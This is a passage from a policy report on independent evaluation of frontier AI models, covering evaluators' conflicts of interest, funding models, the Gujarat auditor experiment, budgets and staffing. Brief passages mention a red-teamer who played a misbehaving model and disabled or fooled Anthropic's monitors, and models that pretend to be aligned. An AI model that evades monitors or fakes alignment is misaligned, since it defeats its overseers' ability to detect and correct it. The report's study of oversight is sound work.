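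A look-back period like this only requires disclosure, whereas a cooling-off period bars people from assessing their former employer's models for a time. In a field of a few hundred people, a long cooling-off period would exclude many of those who know most about how developers work. AI companies and safety officials similarly told Curi that people from the frontier companies are well placed to evaluate models. A reasonable compromise would be four years of disclosure and one year without assessing a former employer. Anyone who opens job talks with the developer under examination should leave the assessment at once, a rule that places little burden on assessors and applies when the temptation to favour the developer is greatest.

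Nobody who works on an assessment should own shares in the developer or its direct competitors, and the organisation should not take investment from these companies. The ban on owning shares should also cover close relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before setting up his organisation, and no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the transfer.

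Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, because they fear trade secrets will leak. This would make evaluators less independent, since a team that can work for only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it. If a bar is unavoidable, it should apply to individuals, so that the organisation can still send a different team to another developer.

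The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for developers as well as evaluators. It asks developers to rely on evaluators that they do not own or govern and with which they have no "other significant commercial business". It also asks that evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings, and that they have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed the letter, all in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan and the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI.

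Some of the signatories run organisations that could compete with consultancies for this work, so the condition about other business also suits them commercially. The condition is still sound, because an evaluator whose colleagues sell a developer's products could lose far more than its fee by publishing bad news.

### Accenture, Goodfire and Apollo Research

The open letter appeared on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The signatories don't mention Accenture, but the condition about other business fits it closely. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it says the money should come from pooled or government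 sources in the long term.

Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI knows how they use it. The arrangement is non-exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several developers as clients makes Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but it still has an interest in the success of a joint business with Anthropic.

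On a plain reading, the partnership meets the letter's condition only if the joint business is insignificant, but the signatories did not define "significant". Accenture could settle much of the doubt by publishing what the joint group earns, and by ensuring that pay and promotion at Faculty, the unit that leads the evaluation, do not depend on it.

An evaluator that is a company can become a takeover target for a developer it works with. OpenAI, which has taken on Goodfire as an assessor, considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't sold, according to the blogger Zvi, citing The Information.

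Goodfire also has a link to OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman notes. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the assessment, because the rule against control covers only control by the developer being assessed. The public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

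A nonprofit has no shares for a developer to buy, although a developer can still hire its staff. A founder who needs investors could set up a company whose constitution bans its sale to any AI developer. The founder could include the ban before the first investment, when no one yet stands to lose billions of dollars from it.

Older accounts describe Apollo Research as a nonprofit and newer ones as a company, but it remains unclear when and why it changed. Apollo invites readers to try Watcher, its commercial monitoring product, on the same web page as its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

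Apollo's work at OpenAI includes judging the company's safeguards. Because Apollo also sells a monitoring product, Watcher, it might gain from finding a developer's own monitoring weak, or from finding it strong if the developer already uses Watcher. These incentives are not evidence of bias, and people who build monitors probably know a good deal about how monitors fail. The simplest precaution is for Apollo to state in each report whether the developer uses Watcher, and to refuse to sell it to a developer during an assessment and for some time afterwards.

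### The objection about effective altruism

Critics also complain that the leading evaluators belong to one small circle. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to companies they would examine and to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important risks. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

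According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman similarly argues that the members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move back and forth.

METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that AI research has always been a small and close-knit community.

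METR's reply about money is a good answer to the charge that developers pay for its opinions. It doesn't fully answer Sacks, because an investor in Anthropic may be neither an AI company nor an executive of one. The reply about Christiano rules out a conflict from holding the board seat, since he did not hold it yet. But by the standard suggested above for job talks, the date when discussions about the seat began would also matter.

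Shared beliefs are harder to handle because no disclosure form covers them. The two parts of the complaint also imply opposite biases, since a conviction that AI could be catastrophic should make an evaluator severe, while friendships at Anthropic should make it lenient. Together they could make it lenient towards Anthropic and severe towards its rivals. Outsiders can look for that pattern wherever one evaluator has examined several companies, as METR did in May 2026.

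The signatories of the open letter want each developer to admit several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has likewise warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. A new organisation that recruits from the same few employers as METR adds little to that variety. Hiring biologists from public health, hackers from commercial security firms and some managers from ordinary auditing would add more.

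## Paying for the work without losing independence

Rules on shares and job offers deal with staff members' conflicts of interest. An organisation's income can also create a conflict, especially when most of it comes from a few funders whose wealth depends on AI.

### Who pays now

The broadest evidence comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It traced every evaluation in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, to the organisation that ran it and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 mapped evaluations themselves. The same outside evaluators recurred across developers, and some took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported these evaluators, and the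 funding was more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

The 68% figure counts evaluations, giving a short written test the same weight as a month of red-teaming, so it doesn't measure how much of the serious scrutiny was internal. The researchers could also see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Concentrated funding is a reason to worry about influence, but it isn't evidence that any funder changed a result.

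METR's funding has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The figures are not quite comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR's donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

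Investors are also funding AI testing. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

The largest sums are commercial. Anthropic pays Accenture a fee for evaluation, and Tom's Guide reports that each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages $200 million a year each, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months. But Tom's Hardware reports that the money is for developing new safeguards, so evaluation may receive only a small part of it.

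### What each kind of money buys

Philanthropy pays for work that no customer has ordered. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to build and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Donations also let nonprofits work inside a developer without charging it, but the developer then gets a donor-funded assessment that it can cite in its own favour.

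Donors can also stop giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop in support may be smaller than these figures suggest, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year gift in the year the donor promises it. Still, Redwood's assets shrank from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and it relied on savings to spend $2.9 million in 2024.

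A harder problem is where donors got their money. Transluce is one of the few organisations that publish how much of their revenue comes from employees of AI developers. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the developers themselves, and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

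Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that passing such money through a charity does not make it independent. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures". He also quotes METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if they knew the full details.

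Bak-Coleman's evidence is about connections and appearances, and he doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. People who give to critics of their own employer may well want the criticism, and an unrestricted gift carries no instructions. But a donor whose savings are mostly Anthropic shares loses money if a report damages Anthropic, and gains if it damages OpenAI, which Transluce is now assessing. Publishing the percentages, as Transluce does, at least lets readers judge. A new organisation should also cap the share of its income that comes from any one developer's founders, investors and staff, and a quarter would be a reasonable limit.

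Investors can pay for engineers and software years before customers do, but they expect a return. A company like Vals AI can seek that return by selling to the many businesses that want to know which model does their work best. Far fewer customers will pay to learn whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the most obvious ones are the developers. An evaluator of catastrophic risks that takes investment will therefore probably need developers' fees later, or a buyer for the whole company.

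Government money can last longer than a donor's interest and has public authority behind it, but it exposes an evaluator to politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of American federal agencies and opened them to more partisan influence. An evaluator can limit its exposure by working for several governments and using public contracts to pay for particular jobs rather than its basic running costs.

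Fees from developers have an advantage over all these sources because the company that creates the risk pays to examine it, and the money grows with the number of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes a list of its clients, although it may omit engagements under $30,000. It lists OpenAI for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Google DeepMind for model evaluations. The list also includes the European Union's AI Office, an investment fund and METR, so Epoch AI does not depend on developers alone.

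Developers gave METR computing credits in its early days, according to the forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. An evaluator that builds its work around such credits depends on the developer almost as much as if it received cash, so it should be able to pay for the same computing itself.

### The auditee-pays problem

In an auditee-pays arrangement, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Before paying anyone, a developer can ask several evaluators how they would approach the job, then hire the one that seems quickest and easiest to work with. Evaluators know that a reputation for leniency helps them win work.

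During the work, the evaluator has to make dozens of judgements, such as whether to spend another week trying to draw out a dangerous ability, whether a borderline result is a failure, and how prominently to print a warning. Being lenient on each of these protects its relationship with the client, so the report can end up milder than the evidence warrants even if nobody lies.

The strength of the temptation depends on more than the current fee:

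cost of candour = fall in the chance of future business × value of that business

Suppose a small evaluator earns $10 million a year, and one developer may offer it a further contract worth $6 million over three years. If a harsh report cuts the chance of that contract from 90% to 50%, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.4 × $6 million, or $2.4 million, which is almost a quarter of a year's income. A large consultancy would also have to count everything else it sells with the developer. For example, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic was to have about 30,000 staff trained to use Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025).

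Competition makes the problem worse because strict evaluators lose work to lenient ones. Their reports look similar, so readers can't easily tell the difference. Careful testing is expensive, so an evaluator that skips some of it can also charge less. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

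The standard warnings come from finance. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Strobl and Xia (cited in the Gujarat study below) made a more systematic comparison, using credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

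A flat fee meets the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that payment must not depend on the findings, although the next contract may still depend on them in practice. Removing the fee doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as experts quoted by NDTV point out, and an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access. For METR, the chance to see inside the next model is the equivalent of a future contract.

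*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit. Such laws guarantee demand for auditors, but they can also spread the practice of developers hiring their own.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different arrangement produces more honest reports comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

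The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that dominated the sample. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a formal review.

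The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
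- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, while standard audits caught only 7%. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and these firms reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

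Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for the entire reduction, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

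The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls the old system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, a straw man. The blogger argues that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. This objection hardly justifies present practice in AI, where developers still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them.

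Reform was slow despite good evidence. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but didn't put them into force until January 2015. That is a long time in AI, so anyone who wants a similar scheme for evaluators should start negotiating it now.

### How much of it applies to AI

The comparison of the same firms under two systems applies most directly. It suggests that a founder shouldn't rely on hiring people of unusual integrity, because ordinary professionals report more truthfully when the arrangement rewards it. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts, and they argue that the parts support one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee. A scheme that pays evaluators centrally but lets developers choose them would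 therefore use only part of the reform, and that part has not been tested on its own.

The re-checks are the practice that AI evaluation could copy soonest. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had misreported *k* results and each had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance of re-checking at least one would be 1 − 0.8^*k*, which is 20% for one misreported result, 49% for three and 67% for five.

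Re-checking a model is harder than re-checking a chimney, though, because the second team needs the same version with the same access, before the developer changes or withdraws it. If the teams' findings differ, one team may just be better at elicitation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, and they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality. Such a body could contract the second team.

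Random assignment would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only two biosecurity teams are qualified, a developer will be fairly sure whom it might get. New evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors must first learn a client's business, and two or three years seems about right for a frontier developer.

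Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant's electricity cut off, whereas an evaluator working under a voluntary agreement has no such threat to back up its findings. More truthful reports might therefore do nothing more than inform the public. No one has measured how often AI evaluators misreport, so the possible gain from reform is unknown.

### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. It cites TÜV, the German inspection system, as a precedent. TÜV began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865.

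Each leading developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set the qualifications for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would move on from a developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

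The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is a public version of the same idea. The federal government would oversee a body that accredits auditors and assigns them to audits, and an opt-in industry fee would pay for them.

Both schemes are voluntary, so a developer could leave after a bad report or never join, and its rivals would then pay for scrutiny that it avoids. Contributors could reduce this risk by committing several years' funding in advance, but only a compulsory levy would remove it.

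Pooled funding stops an examiner from depending on any one developer, but examiners still depend on the industry as a whole. If every contributor disliked a question, such as whether anyone should train the next model, the fund might never commission a study of it. Developers should therefore hold a minority of the votes on the fund's board, and some of the money should come from outside the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest adding philanthropic contributions, although donors who made their fortunes in AI would add little independence.

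Capital spending is a doubtful basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company may report little of it. Total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be a fairer basis. A list of approved methods could also become outdated within a year. Koivula and Tlaie recognise this danger and ask for room to evolve. Pooling money among rivals also raises difficulties under competition law, which is one reason Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit in charge.

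The most serious gap is that a developer can refuse access to an evaluator the fund has paid. Contributors would have to agree in advance to accept any evaluator the fund assigns, perhaps with each allowed one refusal and required to publish the reason.

With these changes, a fund would be better than direct payment and close to what Anthropic says it wants in the long term. A founder can't create such a fund alone but could copy part of it by having a foundation or university hold the developer's fee. The developer would still choose the evaluator, but it would pay in full before the work starts and could not recover the money, whatever the report says.

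### A yearly budget for 50 people

The budget below is for an organisation of 50 people in an expensive American city, in 2026 dollars. Most of the prices are assumptions, and a founder should replace them with local quotes. The computing line has one real reference point, which is METR's estimate that its free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was worth roughly $400,000.

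| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 50 people at an average salary of $240,000, plus 25% for payroll taxes, insurance and pensions | $15.0 million |
| Computing | Ten large investigations at $400,000 each, plus $1 million for the organisation's own machines | $5.0 million |
| Secure premises | 10,000 square feet at $80 each ($0.8 million), plus $1.7 million for separate machines for confidential work, entry controls, constant monitoring and outside security tests | $2.5 million |
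| Specialist trials | One laboratory trial with 100 participants at $15,000 each, plus 500 days of outside experts' time at $2,000 a day | $2.5 million |
| Other costs | Legal advice, insurance, travel, recruitment and accounts | $1.5 million |
| Contingency | 10% of the above | $2.65 million |
| **Total** | | **$29.15 million** |

Pay and computing affect the total most. Raising salaries by a third would add $5.5 million, as would doubling computing costs, and both together would bring the total to about $40 million. Security spending may be hard to cut, since METR needed security consultants to help investigate attacks on its systems in 2026 (METR, 2026).

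The total works out at $583,000 per person, which gives a rough price for an embedded assessment. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years, or about $1.2 million at this rate. The more than 100 technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute would cost at least $58 million a year at the same rate, although British public salaries are probably lower.

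On these figures, METR's $71 million of commitments would fund it for 2.4 years. If four developers each paid $10 million to $50 million a year into the proposed fund, it would raise $40 million to $200 million annually, enough for between one and seven organisations of METR's size.

### What three years of reserves would cost

Three years of full spending comes to $87.5 million, or $96.5 million if costs rise by 5% a year. To save the lower sum over five years, the organisation would need to raise an extra $17.5 million a year, bringing its yearly target to $46.6 million. A cheaper plan would cover only staff, premises and other running costs, and suspend large investigations and trials in an emergency. This would cost $57 million for three years, before any contingency.

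Few donors will want to give $87.5 million for an organisation to hold in reserve, and most organisations don't need that much to withstand the loss of one funder. If this organisation had Transluce's mix of income, with 38% from employees of two developers, and all of those donors stopped giving at once, it would lose about $11 million a year. A reserve of one year's spending would cover that loss for more than two and a half years, which is enough time to publish an unwelcome report and find new donors.

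A three-year reserve protects an evaluator if several funding sources fail together. A collapse in the value of AI companies would reduce donations from their employees, money from investors and fees from developers at the same time, perhaps just as the companies were cutting their own safety teams. An evaluator that receives a gift of AI shares should therefore sell them immediately and keep its reserve in cash and government bonds.

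## Recruiting and training red-teamers

In September 2026, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the obstacle was talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which repeats the interview, adds that METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. That figure is the top of a range in METR's job postings, so the interview doesn't show that candidates were turning down that much.

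### The size of the shortage

METR has grown steadily but slowly. METR's *Head of People*, an advertisement for someone to run its recruitment, put its staff at about 20 in late 2024. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put the number at 30 in April 2026, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff that October. Growing from 20 people to 35 in about 22 months means a net gain of one person every six weeks. In November, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as its leaders and policy staff.

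The lowest salary METR advertises for technical work has risen. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. Its December 2025 listing, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. By August 2026 the starting salary for a job running evaluations was $286,000. These are different jobs, and referral bonuses are common in the technology industry, so the figures are only weak evidence that qualified candidates are scarce.

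Some people in the field have seen too few jobs rather than too few applicants. In 2023 the founder of another evaluation organisation guessed that AI safety had two to 20 times as many able applicants as jobs. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one also included those who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. The guess is now old, and he made it while arguing for more organisations like his own.

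It doesn't necessarily contradict Barnes, though. An organisation can have many applicants but very few who could run an assessment without close supervision. It can then take only as many beginners as its experienced staff can teach. If four senior evaluators each train two beginners at a time, for six months, and spend a third of their working hours on it, the organisation gains 16 trained people a year, about twice METR's net rate, and gives up the equivalent of 1.3 senior staff. Losing that time is painful when a developer allows only a few days for a test, but a founder who never accepts the loss will always be competing for the same experienced people.

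### What each role requires

Machine-learning engineers do most of the elicitation. They connect a model to tools and to a scaffold, a program that lets it work through a task in many steps, and adjust both until the results stop improving. If they give up too early, the model looks weaker than it is. METR's August 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail. METR lists an understanding of research as desirable and doesn't ask for experience in AI safety.

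Other engineers keep the test systems running, sometimes with many thousands of sealed-off software environments active at once. For these engineers, METR (2026) requires at least eight years' professional experience of cloud systems, counts familiarity with AI safety as a bonus, and offers $285,548 to $428,581. The person leading the development of new tests needs a less common skill, which METR describes as weighing how informative a test would be against the effort of building and running it.

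Offensive-security specialists design tests of a model's hacking ability and attack the developer's own precautions. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI model and, according to METR, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Today's models do their hardest thinking in text that a monitor can read, so someone from ordinary security work has to learn to plan attacks with that in mind.

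Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's advice would work. They need laboratory experience, because published methods often omit small practical steps that an experiment depends on, and a model that can supply those steps is more worrying than one that can recite a textbook. A virologist is not qualified to judge the synthesis of a nerve agent, so a team that covers both biological and chemical weapons needs at least two specialists, or four if a second specialist in the same field is to check each one's work.

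Statisticians work out how much a result proves. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. The test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a success rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, a criminal with ten independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A team without a statistician could easily report the 20 failures as reassuring.

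Investigators read transcripts to look for problems the scores don't show. For example, a model may only be pretending to be aligned, which is one way Anthropic says an evaluation can fail, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Good investigators also check whether the transcripts are complete, as the Hugging Face team did with OpenAI's. There is no degree in this work, but a trainee can learn it by reading old transcripts in which a colleague has planted falsified records. A founder can use the same exercise to select candidates.

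The last group negotiates access and protects secrets. A careless message can harm people outside the organisation as well as its reputation. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. An evaluator needs someone who knows which conversations a contract allows and keeps a record of them.

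The training times in this table are estimates. The first column of times applies to someone who already does related work, and the second to a school-leaver.

| Role | Where such people work now | From a related job | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | AI developers, start-ups, ordinary software companies | 1–6 months | 5–7 years |
| Offensive-security specialist | Security consultancies, companies' own red teams, military and intelligence agencies | 3–6 months | 4–6 years |
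| Biologist or chemist | Universities, drug companies, public-health and defence laboratories | 3–6 months | 8–10 years |
| Statistician | Universities, clinical trials, official statistics, technology companies | 1–3 months | 5–7 years |
| Transcript investigator | AI safety groups, fraud investigation, computer incident response, journalism | 6–12 months | No established route |
| Negotiator and keeper of secrets | Law firms, compliance departments, government security offices | 3–6 months | 5–8 years |

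A founder who needs a working team within two years has to recruit people who already have a profession and teach them AI evaluation. Training people from scratch takes longer and matters mainly to governments and universities.

### Why people leave

The skills of a good tester are worth more to model developers than to testing organisations. *Why eval startups fail* (Liao, 2025) explains why, using the example of data collection. Testing and post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training, both require carefully collected examples. Post-training needs far more of them, and a well-refined model can earn hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while the income from a test is limited to what its buyers will pay. The same person can therefore earn more, and have more influence over models, by moving to post-training. Liao cites three researchers who left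 Epoch AI, where they evaluated AI agents, to found a company that makes post-training tools.

Liao writes about commercial start-ups and makes an exception for safety evaluation, where some organisations have survived. His evidence is also limited to one example and his own observation of the industry. But the mechanism should still apply to safety evaluators, because they employ the same kinds of engineer.

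Base pay may no longer be the main difference between what evaluators and AI developers offer. METR's *Careers* offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matches pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. An older posting in METR's job listings offered pay competitive with local technology companies "excluding equity", and a nonprofit can't match a developer's equity. Suppose an engineer could earn a salary of $400,000 at either an evaluator or a developer, but the developer would add $300,000 a year in shares. Staying with the evaluator for four years would cost the engineer $1.2 million, or more if the shares rose.

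An evaluator can offer other things, such as the chance to examine several companies' systems and publish the findings. An American nonprofit like METR can also sponsor foreign recruits for a skilled-worker visa without entering the annual lottery that companies face. This helps it attract people and also keep them, since someone on such a visa usually has to go through the lottery to move to a developer. Employers should be careful not to exploit this restriction.

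### Five developers and four risks

Suppose that society wanted a team permanently assigned to each major risk at each leading developer. The developers might be Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The risks might be biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. With six people in each team, the calculation is:

5 developers × 4 risks × 6 people = 120 people

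METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and so does Apollo Research's team at OpenAI. Those 120 people also need support staff. METR lists seven operations staff and 25 technical staff, and the same ratio would add 34 people, for a total of 154. They would cost about $90 million a year, at the cost per head of a 50-person organisation in an expensive American city.

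METR's 25 technical staff could fill four of the 20 teams if they did no other work. At its recent growth rate, METR would take more than ten years to reach 120 employees. The field may already employ a few hundred people, but many of them do research, serve governments or build new tests, and the field's staff are spread unevenly across the risks.

A cheaper plan would assess each risk at each developer once a year. Zvi reports that Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months. If each team did two such assessments a year and spent the other four months on research and new tests, ten teams with a total of 60 people could cover every risk at every developer. The drawback is that the length of task AI can complete may grow eightfold between annual visits.

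Both figures depend on the assumption that every team is equally useful everywhere. But biosecurity specialists could test several developers' models with the same questions, while loss-of-control researchers have to learn each company's internal systems. A founder filling 60 posts should give more than half to loss-of-control researchers.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, told Congress in June 2012 that it had a continuous onsite presence at each of the 19 largest banking companies, with an examiner-in-charge leading each team (OCC, 2012). Even six people per bank would make 114 examiners, almost as many as the full scheme for AI would need. By late 2026, Anthropic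 and OpenAI were the only frontier developers to have announced resident evaluators.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects that a team that has to read as much as the company's employees do and also design its own tests will use most of its capacity keeping up. He wants developers to admit more evaluators as their models improve. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the same announcement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since METR's six people could find serious faults in what they examine and still leave most of the company unexamined.

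Banking also shows how long training can take. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American regulator, needs three years to train someone to lead a bank examination, according to Axios' *Watchdog warns DOGE cuts threaten financial system* (2025). AI evaluators don't have that long, so they recruit people who already know their subject.

Legal powers don't guarantee enough staff. From 2017 to 2023 the FDIC did not adequately staff its team for Signature Bank, and it has admitted that more examiners might have helped it identify the weaknesses behind the bank's failure in March 2023. In 2025 the FDIC's division for complex institutions lost more than 20% of its staff, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

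Resident examiners may also become too friendly with the people they examine. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* notes that critics have often blamed the OCC's residency programme, which began in the 1990s, for this capture. One argument for moving examiners into a shared office is that they could compare practices at different banks. AI evaluators can get some of the same benefit by rotating. If each evaluator spends one year in three away from any developer, keeping 120 of them inside developers requires a staff of 180.

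### Where new people could come from

Fellowships pay newcomers to work on a research project for a few months, usually with an experienced mentor. One of them, MATS, led directly to a new evaluator, Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn took part in early 2023, developed his research plan there and met some of the people who became Apollo's first members. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Another participant did his MATS project at Redwood Research and stayed on its staff afterwards.

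The broadest evidence comes from a grant-maker that funds many such programmes. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four greatest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the grant-maker's team funded. Respondents most often named university groups (25%), followed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20%). Only 2% named MATS, and 2% named Redwood's training courses.

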